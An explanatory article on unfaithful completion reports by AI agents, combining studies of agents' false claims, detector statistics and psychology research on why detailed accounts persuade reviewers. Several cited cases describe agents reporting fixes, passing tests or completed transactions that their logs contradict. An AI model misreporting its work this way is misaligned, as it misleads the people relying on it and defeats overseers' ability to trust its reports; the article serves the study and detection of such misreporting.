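# Why detailed AI agent reports mislead reviewers, and which signs of falsehood hold up

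## What a completion report says and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. A person might ask it to fix a bug, rebook a flight or review a folder of documents. The agent works for minutes or hours, often with nobody watching, and then writes a completion report that describes what it did and what resulted. This report is often all that anyone reads before accepting the work.

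In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 completion reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The reports are often full of specific details, such as file names, test counts and explanations of what went wrong. People tend to believe a specific account over a vague one, but an agent can supply details whether or not it did the work. So a reviewer needs to know which features of a report, or of the records behind it, distinguish true claims from false ones.

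### The records a task leaves

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. A program that only auto-completes code doesn't count. The language model itself produces only text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model. Each request for an action is a tool call. In coding work, a tool call might open a file, edit it, run a terminal command or start a second agent (a subagent) on part of the job.

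*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, with 2 million tool calls. Much of the research on completion reports draws on this collection, including the study by Yang and colleagues. The developers opted in to public logging, so the collection over-represents early adopters and public code.

A reviewer can have up to five things to look at after a task is finished: the user's request, any plan the agent wrote before starting, the completion report it wrote at the end, the action log kept by the harness, and the state of the work. The action log lists every tool call in order, along with its result. The state of the work is the files, database or website as the agent left them.

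*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) calls the plan and the report narration, and points out that the agent does not compose the log. The log is therefore better evidence, though the agent still influences it by choosing which commands to run and how much of their output to keep.

The log and the final state can also conflict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", when the test of success is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build other agents, warns that a log entry marked as completed does not show that the workspace ended up in the right condition. The final state is better evidence when a reviewer can still inspect it, but often it no longer exists. Yang and colleagues could not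 restore the original working environments from their transcripts, and they left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

Even with all this available, people read the report, mostly because it is short. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median log held 59 actions and the median report four claims. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents at work. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end", though another insisted on reading every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and most handed over small tasks. Later agents depend on reports too, because an agent that resumes a long job in a fresh session has only the earlier records to go on.

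### A database fix that created no tables

Yang and colleagues open with a case from SWE-chat. A developer's program was failing with errors about missing database tables, and the developer asked an agent to repair the program's database setup. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, then reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before the program's checkpoint and shadow indexers queried them.

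The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine and found the fault only after the developer objected. The routine processed its SQL (the language of database commands) in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine ran but discarded all its commands and created nothing.

The agent's account therefore had a true part and a false part:

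- The agent added the set-up calls. This was true, and anyone who opened the changed files would have found them.
- The tables would now exist when the indexers needed them. This was false, and so was the implication that the errors were fixed.

A reviewer who compared the report with the list of code changes would have been reassured. To catch the error, someone had to run the program, check the database, or read the routine closely enough to notice what it did with comments.

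### What a claim can be about

Here, a claim is one checkable statement in a report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted 20,641 claims and found that 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5% about non-actions, such as "I did not modify the config". Claims about causes and claims about scope (how much the work covered) should also be treated as separate kinds because they need different evidence.

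| Kind of claim | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Created PR #117" | A tool call in the log that did it |
| Outcome | "All tests pass" | The final state, or a logged check of that state |
| Scope | The agent read every file | A full list of the files, compared with the log |
| Cause | This component is why there is no sound | An observation that rules out other causes |

Action claims are the easiest to check. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's pull-request example, the log held eleven calls that inspected an automated test run and none that created a pull request (a proposal to merge code). A non-action claim holds up if no log entry shows the agent touching the thing named.

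To support an outcome claim, an agent must act and then check whether the action worked. The same researchers found that one agent reported "All tests pass" when every command it had run was a text search over the test files, and it had never started the tests. They note that outcome claims are the ones readers most need to check and the hardest to confirm directly from a log.

Checking a claim about scope requires a complete inventory of what the agent examined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then used the logs to work out which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, but a file name in a command did not count. Because this standard is lenient, an agent that claims a full review without meeting it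 has plainly overstated its coverage.

Causal claims are even harder to check. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent blamed silent audio on a component that "doesn't carry audio data". A delegated assessment had offered this only as a possibility, and nothing the agent observed singled out that component.

One sentence can make several kinds of claim. For example, "This ensures tables exist" states both an outcome (the tables exist) and its cause (the agent's edit).

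### Grounded, unsupported and false claims

A claim is grounded if the action log or the final state supports it in the scope the claim states. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code. The new version had not started yet, so the result did not support the claim.

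A claim is unsupported if it goes beyond what the records show, and false if it conflicts with them. Another agent in the same study ran Biome, a tool that finds errors in code, and filtered the output down to one summary line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean". The summary line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found problems. The claim was therefore unsupported when the agent wrote it, and a later check showed that it was also false by turning up a formatting error.

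A claim can be supported without a direct check. For example, an agent installed some packages and reported that this had generated the usual lock file. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim without a separate look at the file, because a successful install normally produces one.

Researchers define false reports differently, which affects every rate they publish. Smyth and colleagues count an overclaim when an agent reports work that its own log shows it did not do, even if the delivered work is good. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counts a false success when an agent says it completed a task but the final state shows otherwise, as when an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through but the database has no record of it. An agent that says it checked every file but skipped half can still reach the right verdict, which is an overclaim without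 a false success. The database repair is the reverse case, because the agent made the edit it described but the tables still did not exist. *AgentSWE* labels a report "unsupported" only when the records contradict it.

An echoed fabrication is an unsupported claim that repeats the request, the plan or the success criteria as if they were results. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes an example. After a customer repays a loan, the bank has to release its lien, its legal claim on the title to the customer's property. In two attempts at this task, the agent asked the bank's collateral team to release the lien. In one, it told the customer that the lien "is being released", which was fair. In the other, it cited an eleven-digit title number and said the lien "has been released", although its own request still asked the team to sign and send the title. The title already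 had that number before any release, so the number was not evidence of one. A reviewer in the scenario looked over both statements, and both went out to the customer.

Agents also misreport their work in ordinary coding sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined episodes in which developers had objected to an agent's account of its work. In about 28% of them, the agent had reported meeting a condition the developer set, despite visible evidence that something was missing or a constraint was unmet. The sample excludes misreports that nobody objected to.

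However, a report that repeats the request isn't necessarily false. If the collateral team had already signed the release, the same sentence with the same title number would have been true. Any accurate report of a successful task will repeat much of the request, because the request describes the intended result.

A false claim isn't necessarily a lie, either. Lying requires an intention to deceive, which logs and databases don't record. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in a way that requires no judgement about intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that in the unsupported claims they read, the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. A reviewer deciding whether to accept the work faces the same practical problem whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

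### How much a cue is worth

A cue is any feature of a report or log that a reader might use to judge whether a claim is true, such as a confident closing line, an exact number, or the absence of a test run from the log. How much a cue should change the reader's judgment depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all claims that are false, whether or not the cue is present. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the cue appears with false claims divided by the rate at which it appears with true ones. If a phrase appears in 30% of false claims and 30% of true ones, its ratio is 1, and seeing it shouldn't change the reader's judgment.

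Medicine has used this arithmetic for a long time. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines the ratio as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the rule for using it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are those the reader should assign after seeing the cue.

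Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that compares each claim in a report with the log. Reviewers can use its flags as a cue that a claim is false or unsupported. The team tested it on 2,356 claims that they had been able to settle by hand. Their published percentages imply that it flagged 421 of the 484 false or unsupported claims (87%) and 42 of the 1,872 sound ones (2.2%), a likelihood ratio of about 39. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds of 484 to 1,872, or 0.26, gives posterior odds of about 10, which is a 91% chance that a flagged claim is false or unsupported. For an unflagged claim, the chance was still about 3%.

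The base rate matters as much as the cue. If only 2% of claims were bad, the same alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 39, would be right just 44% of the time. Habibzadeh gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A positive result means about a 98% chance of cancer in an 80-year-old man, if 80% of such men have the disease, but under 5% in a 25-year-old, if 0.5% do. Likelihood ratios can also change between settings. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests gave more false alarms where the disease was more common, so a ratio measured on one set of agents and tasks may be different on another.

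Studies of detectors usually report three other numbers:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right. FaithDetector raised 463 alarms and 421 were right, so its precision was 91%.
- Recall is the share of bad claims that the detector catches. It caught 421 of 484, or 87%.
- AUROC applies to detectors that give each case a score. It is the chance that a random false case scores higher than a random true one, so an AUROC of 0.8 means that the false case scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

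A detector's precision falls as false claims become rarer, even if it ranks cases just as well as before. When false claims are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

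## How specific detail makes an account more believable

A reviewer who doesn't open the log has to judge a completion report by how it reads, and the amount of detail is one of the easiest things to notice. In the 1980s, psychologists began using court cases to measure how detail affects belief. Their experiments, research on how people estimate probabilities, and some newer tests of answers written by language models help explain why a detailed agent report might persuade a reviewer.

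### Experiments with mock jurors

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had mock jurors read summaries of court cases with conflicting eyewitness accounts. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative detail of the two sides' accounts influenced which witnesses the jurors found credible and how much negligence they assigned to each party. In a criminal case about a robbery and murder, detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected judgments of credibility and guilt.

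The researchers also looked at the reasons jurors gave. Some jurors had inferred that the more detailed witness had a better memory, both for the details and for the offender. This inference is the main explanation for why small details lead jurors to trust an identification.

In 1989 Bell and Loftus published a follow-up, *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, about details that had little or nothing to do with the crime. Bell describes one of its experiments in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*. College students read a case in which the culprit had dropped some goods from a store. A prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and a defence witness said it was someone else. In one version the defence witness called the goods "a few store items", and in another "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness always said "a few store items".

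The extra detail about the sweets and the drink had no significant effect on judgments of guilt if the items never came up again. But when the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember them, 47% of jurors voted guilty if the defence witness was vague, and only 6% did if the defence witness named them. Jurors also thought the detailed witness had a better memory of the culprit's face.

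In the other 1989 experiment, Bell and Loftus tested details about a bystander as well as the culprit. *Detailed information mitigates confidence inflation*, by Iida, Itsukushima and Mah, describes eight versions, which varied whether the items belonged to the culprit or the bystander, whether the prosecution witness named them, and whether the defence witness named them. Witnesses who gave more detail seemed more credible, and it made no clear difference whether the detail concerned the culprit. Detail about the bystander's shopping also influenced judgments of guilt when the defence witness was vague.

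*Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997) tested whether a detail has to be unusual to help a witness. First, 50 students listed or rated the things people typically buy in a convenience store. Another 283 participants read about a convenience store robbery with two conflicting witnesses, each of whom mentioned a typical item, an atypical item or no item. When only one witness gave a detail, participants rated that witness more favourably, even if the detail was typical. A typical detail is weak evidence that the witness saw anything, because someone who was never in the store could have guessed it.

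### How firm the effect is

Not every study found an effect. Bell reports that in four studies by Bell and Jones (1994), minor details made no statistically significant difference to how honest people seemed. *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (Jones, 1994), a master's thesis, varied the amount of trivial detail, the strength of the witness's memory and the witness's confidence. Detail had no effect on judgments of guilt or on ratings of the witness's accuracy, competence and consistency. The thesis is by Jennings Bryan Jones and Bell's co-author was J. B. Jones, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

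Two possible explanations partly reconcile the null results with the earlier findings. First, detail is thought to make witnesses more believable by suggesting that they have a good memory, but Bell and Jones measured honesty, and an honest witness can have a poor memory. Second, jurors in the thesis had other information about the witness's memory, so they had less need to infer it from the details. Both explanations are guesses, though, and Heath and colleagues found that detail generally improved ratings in a study that asked about both honesty and memory.

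Iida and colleagues ran newer experiments with students at the University of Tokyo. In the main experiment, 136 participants read about a witness who was 50% sure of an identification at the police station and 100% sure in court. Some versions gave no good reason for the change. In others, the witness had since remembered that the robber "stole some items" or stole "two Clorets and one Mintia", which are brands of sweets. The specific reason raised average ratings of accuracy, reliability, consistency and guilt by 0.24 to 0.52 standard deviations compared with the vague one.

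However, the experiment was too small to show that these differences were real. After exclusions there were about 30 people in each group, which the researchers calculated gave only about a 53% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The margins of error for all four comparisons included zero. In a second experiment with 132 students, the remembered items were things a customer had bought before the robbery, and the data favoured no difference in perceived accuracy between the vague and specific reasons.

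Another reason for caution is that a larger study failed to reproduce a related effect. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke found that people were more likely to believe trivia when it was worded concretely. "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", although both are false and contain the same information. With 46 participants, they measured an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment with 246 people in person and 220 online, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

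That replication tested wording rather than added information, so it doesn't refute the juror experiments. It does suggest that a concrete style has little effect by itself, and it shows how much an impressive early result can shrink in a larger sample. The drop from 47% to 6% comes from one condition of one experiment, so it is weak evidence that the effect would be as large elsewhere. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Detail sometimes helps a witness, and seems to help most when the rival account is visibly vaguer.

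### Why an added detail can make a story seem more likely

Jurors in these experiments were judging a witness. Detail can also change how likely the story itself seems, whoever tells it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied this using a basic law of probability, the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A claim with an added detail is never more likely to be true than the claim alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent fixed a login bug and, if it did, a 70% chance that an expired token caused the bug. For that reader, "I fixed the bug, which came from an expired token" has a 56% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The explanation makes the statement more informative but less likely to be true than "I fixed the bug" alone.

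People often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of the person, and being a feminist fits their picture of Linda.

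Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave problems to 103 internists, including one about a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual. Most of the internists ranked both symptoms together as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they broke the conjunction rule in an average of 91% of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more than medical expertise did. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error in the Linda problem, compared with 82% of untrained students who answered it in a similar format.

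The examples closest to completion reports involve causes and motives. In one, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked what the police might conclude by likelihood. One group's list said he had killed an employee, and 23% of that group ranked this above his being a drug addict. Another group's list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it rules out killings for any other reason.

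Professional forecasters responded in the same way. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Some of these errors may come from how people understand the word "probable". Critics have argued that it has several everyday meanings, and that many people take it to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman addressed part of this objection by having students bet on rolls of a die, with instructions that never used the word. With real money at stake, 65% still bet on a longer sequence that contained a shorter, and therefore more likely, one. Even if the critics are right, a reviewer who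 accepts an agent's report because it is plausible may still be accepting false claims.

A more important limit is that the details have to be connected. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. So the fallacy should matter most for reports that tell a causal story, in which the agent found a fault, made the right change and solved the problem, and less for lists of unrelated edits.

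Tversky and Kahneman describe the same effect in court, where a lawyer who guesses at a motive or a method may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, even though each guess makes the full account less probable. They quote *The Mikado* on details that lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

Trusting a detailed account can still be reasonable. The conjunction rule compares two descriptions of the world, but a reader of testimony also knows that a particular source gave the description, and some details are hard to supply without having been there. If witnesses who saw the event give such details more often than witnesses who didn't, the details are useful evidence that a witness saw it. The jurors reasoned this way about memory, but the reasoning works only when details are harder to produce without the knowledge they seem to show.

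### How errors add up over ten claims

The conjunction rule has a practical consequence for long reports, even when every claim in them is quite reliable. Suppose a report makes ten claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, so that an error in one says nothing about the others. The chance that all ten are true is:

0.97 × 0.97 × … × 0.97 (ten times) = 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

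About a quarter of such reports contain at least one false claim, although 97% of all their claims are true. The table gives the chance that a report is entirely true for other lengths and levels of reliability.

| Claims in the report | Each 99% likely | Each 97% likely | Each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 12% |

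Real claims are rarely independent. If an agent never ran the tests, its claims about how many passed, whether new errors appeared and whether the fix worked may all be false. When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain an error, but those that do contain several. If each of ten claims has a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true can be as high as 97%, if they are always all true or all false, and as low as 70%, if no two errors ever occur in the same report.

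People tend to miss how small chances of error add up over many steps. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who judge by imagining scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A careful plan can be just as likely to fail, but failure seems less likely because it can happen in many ways that are each improbable. A report on finished work invites the same error because each step looks fine on its own.

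A short report can be as risky to trust as a detailed one, even though it makes fewer claims. "The import now works" may depend on the same ten steps that a longer report lists, and it is false if a necessary step failed. The longer report at least gives a reviewer ten things to check. But the number of details can make a reader more confident in the whole report, even though each detail is another chance for it to be wrong.

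### Unpacking a description

The conjunction fallacy concerns things that must all be true. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied a different case, in which any one of several possibilities would be enough. Their theory, set out in *Support Theory* (1994), holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

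P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for H and s(A) is the support for A. Listing the specific possibilities inside a general description, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases the description's support. If unpacking H raised its support from 3 to 4 while A stayed at 2, the judged probability of H would rise from 60% to 67% without any new evidence. Unpacking A instead would lower the judged probability of H.

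Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the last of these got 50% on average. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave a total of 69% to these three diagnoses and "none of the above", although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

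Redelmeier and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and naming a possibility makes it more prominent even if they already knew about it. They also asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average estimates added up to 164%, which forgetting can hardly explain.

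Unpacking also affected decisions. Medical students all read about the same patient, who had lupus, a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named more serious conditions.

These findings don't transfer directly to a list of completed steps. The diagnoses were alternatives, so only one had to be right, whereas the claims in a completion report usually all have to be. But the findings do apply to possibilities that a report doesn't spell out. A typical report details how the work succeeded and leaves failure as a vague "something might be wrong". According to support theory, readers will underrate a possibility described so loosely, and should think failure more likely once someone lists the forms it could take, such as a test that never ran, a change that didn't load or a check on the wrong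 version. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors unpack the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence.

### Longer answers from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about AI text in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers showed people multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

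In the part of the study that tested length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. The models wrote explanations in three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the next longest 24 to 34. The shortest, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Each length came in three versions, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

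People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The data were over 100 times more likely if the first difference was real than if it wasn't, and 25 times more likely if the second was. The stated level of confidence also had a strong effect, and people trusted an answer less when it included "I am not sure."

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers without an explanation. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and there was moderate evidence that they didn't differ. Each question appeared about equally often with each type of explanation, so a long explanation was about as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). People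 still treated it as a reason to believe the answer.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about detail. The long explanations contained more reasons and specifics as well as more words, so the study can't separate their effects on confidence. The participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model was. The age of the models matters less because the experiment tested how people respond to text. If anything, newer models write more fluent explanations.

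Wording did help people judge answers when it reflected the model's internal confidence. Language models assign internal probabilities to their possible answers, and these separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did, with scores between 0.75 and 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings using only the cases where the stated confidence matched the internal confidence. People were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in those cases, because "I am not sure" tended to accompany answers more likely to be wrong.

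*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a related experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing extra information. People who saw a model's answer became more confident in their own answers, especially when they also saw the model's level of confidence. The experiment didn't vary length or detail, but it does show that a model's text can change how sure people are of their own judgment, as well as what they think of the model.

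### From witnesses to agents

None of these experiments used completion reports. The jurors read about robberies and accidents, and the people in the AI studies answered quiz questions. The claim that detail makes reviewers accept agents' work is therefore an inference, and some parts of it have better support than others.

The juror experiments are the weaker basis for conclusions about reviewers. Their strongest result came from a contrast between two witnesses, one of whom had to admit to not remembering, but a reviewer usually has only one report. In the 1989 experiment, detail did not significantly affect the verdict when nobody drew attention to the contrast. Reviewers can also often open a file or run a test, while jurors cannot revisit the scene. Developers differ widely in how much of this checking they do.

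The study by Steyvers and colleagues is closer to a developer's situation in the two ways that matter most, because its participants judged one account at a time and a language model had written it. The obvious difference is that a developer knows far more about the project under review than those participants knew about the exam questions. That knowledge should help with claims the developer can check from memory, such as whether a file exists or a function does what the report says. It helps less with claims about what happened during the session, which the developer didn't watch. The doctors' errors in the conjunction and unpacking studies also suggest that expertise alone is not enough.

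A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take finished tasks, half of them done correctly and half not, and write a sparse and a detailed report for each. Reviewers would see one version at random and decide whether to accept the work. Detail would be helping reviewers if it led them to accept more good work but no more bad work. If acceptance rose equally for both, reviewers would be responding to agents' reports as Steyvers's participants responded to long explanations.

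## When detail separates true accounts from false ones, and why agent reports differ

The jurors who trusted the more detailed witness had some evidence for doing so. When people lie about something they did or saw, their accounts tend to contain less detail than true ones, and this is one of the best-supported signs of lying. The difference comes from how people remember events, how hard they find it to invent them, and how much they fear being caught. An AI agent writing a completion report differs from a person in all three respects.

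### Why true accounts should contain more detail

In 1981 the psychologists Johnson and Raye proposed reality monitoring, a theory of how the features of a memory reveal where it came from. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, explain what the theory implies for lies. A memory of a real event comes from the senses, so an account of it should include what the person saw, heard or felt, where things were, and the order of events. A false account comes from thought or imagination, so it should include fewer of these details. According to *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, researchers who used visual, auditory and temporal details to separate liars from truth-tellers have reported accuracies of 63% to 82%.

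The verifiability approach, which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher set out in 2014, counts only the details that someone could check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a burglary suspect. If she says she was alone in her kitchen at the time, investigators may struggle to confirm it, but they have more to check if she says she was on the number 25 bus. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, lists as checkable the activities that named people took part in or witnessed, those that a camera recorded, and those that left traces such as phone calls or receipts.

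The approach assumes that liars know detailed accounts are more believable, but also that an investigator might check the details. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher predicted that liars would therefore give fewer checkable details and more uncheckable ones than truth-tellers. Liars did give fewer checkable details, but they gave about the same number of uncheckable ones. A later analysis of 28 comparisons found the same pattern.

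*Verbal Lie Detection* reports that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations across 14 studies. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time. The gap widens when interviewers ask people to include details that an investigator could check, because truth-tellers respond to the request more than liars do.

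### Judges who looked only at detail

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Verschuere, Lin and colleagues tested whether untrained people could use this difference to spot lies. In most of their nine studies, judges assessed accounts that students gave of what they had just done on a university campus. The truth-tellers described their real activities. The liars had carried out a mock theft of an exam and claimed to have been there for ordinary reasons.

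In the first four studies, some judges rated how truthful each statement was, using any signs they liked, and overall they could not tell lies from truths. Other judges, who did not know the study was about lying, rated only how detailed or checkable the statements were, and they gave clearly higher ratings to the true ones. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers averaged the ratings of each statement and used a cut-off score to sort the statements into true and false. They sorted 65% to 67% correctly using the detail ratings, and 50% to 52% using the truthfulness ratings.

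In Study 5, judges could still use detail to tell true accounts from false ones when they knew they were looking for lies. In Study 7, judges rated how much speakers looked away, a popular but poor sign of lying, and gave similar ratings to liars and truth-tellers.

Study 6 came closest to a practical test. Interviewers questioned 44 students and scored each account for detail from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any account that scored 6 or more as true. This rule was right 79% of the time. The published percentages imply that 21 of the 23 true accounts passed, along with 7 of the 21 false ones, so true accounts were about 2.7 times as likely to pass. If half of all accounts were true, about 73% of those that passed would be true.

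Studies 8 and 9 tested whether detail works better alone than in combination with other features. Judges made the final decision about each statement themselves. Those who used only detail were right about 59% of the time in Study 8 and 66% in Study 9. Judges in the comparison group rated detail and three other features, such as emotion and unexpected complications, rather than relying on intuition. They were right 54% of the time in Study 8 and 59% in Study 9.

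Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. Judges who used only detail and a fixed cut-off were slightly more accurate than judges who used several features, as in Study 9, but the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the advantage was real as if it wasn't. Without a fixed cut-off, as in Study 8, judges who used only detail did slightly worse. This casts doubt on the advice to ignore everything else, but not on the usefulness of detail, because the judges who used several features also rated detail, and every group did better than chance.

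In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) compared the detail rule with unguided judgment in three further studies, and the rule was more accurate in each. The table shows the share of correct decisions in all the studies where individual judges decided whether a statement was true.

| Study | Detail only | Comparison group | What the comparison group used |
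|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, Study 8 | 58.9% | 54.3% | Detail and three other features |
| Verschuere and colleagues, Study 9 | 66.4% | 59.1% | Detail and three other features |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, no fixed cut-off | 62.4% | 64.2% | Detail and three other features |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, fixed cut-off | 67% | 64.2% | Detail and three other features |
| Lob and colleagues, Study 1 | 60.9% | 52.6% | Their own judgment |
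| Lob and colleagues, Study 2 | 71.8% | 56.9% | Their own judgment |
| Lob and colleagues, Study 3 | 73.4% | 48.2% | Their own judgment |

These results are less independent than they look, because Lob and colleagues took all their statements from the 44 interviews in Study 6, and Verschuere and colleagues reused the same interviews in Studies 7, 8 and 9. Hundreds of judges assessed only a few dozen students in one invented situation. In one set that Lob and colleagues used, the true statements averaged 694 words and the false ones 262, so a judge could have done well just by noticing which students talked longer.

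In their second and third studies, Lob and colleagues also showed some judges videos in which the truth-tellers tended to look away and the liars didn't. The detail rule was less accurate with these videos, even though judges using it were told to consider only detail. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 60% in Study 2, which was no better than unguided judgment. In Study 3 it fell from 79% to 68%, still well above the accuracy of judges without a rule. People seem to find it hard to ignore a misleading sign, even when they have a better one.

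### How weak the cue usually is

Most supposed signs of lying barely distinguish liars from truth-tellers. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues combined the research on 158 of these signs. For the 88 that Verschuere and colleagues cite, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was 0.10 standard deviations, which is so small that the two groups overlap almost completely. The difference in detail was larger, at about 0.30 standard deviations.

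Even the small published differences may be too large. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show how small studies and the tendency to publish only positive results can inflate estimates enough to make a useless cue appear to work. Lob and colleagues say that detail was the one exception in Luke's analysis, so it seems to be a real but modest cue in people.

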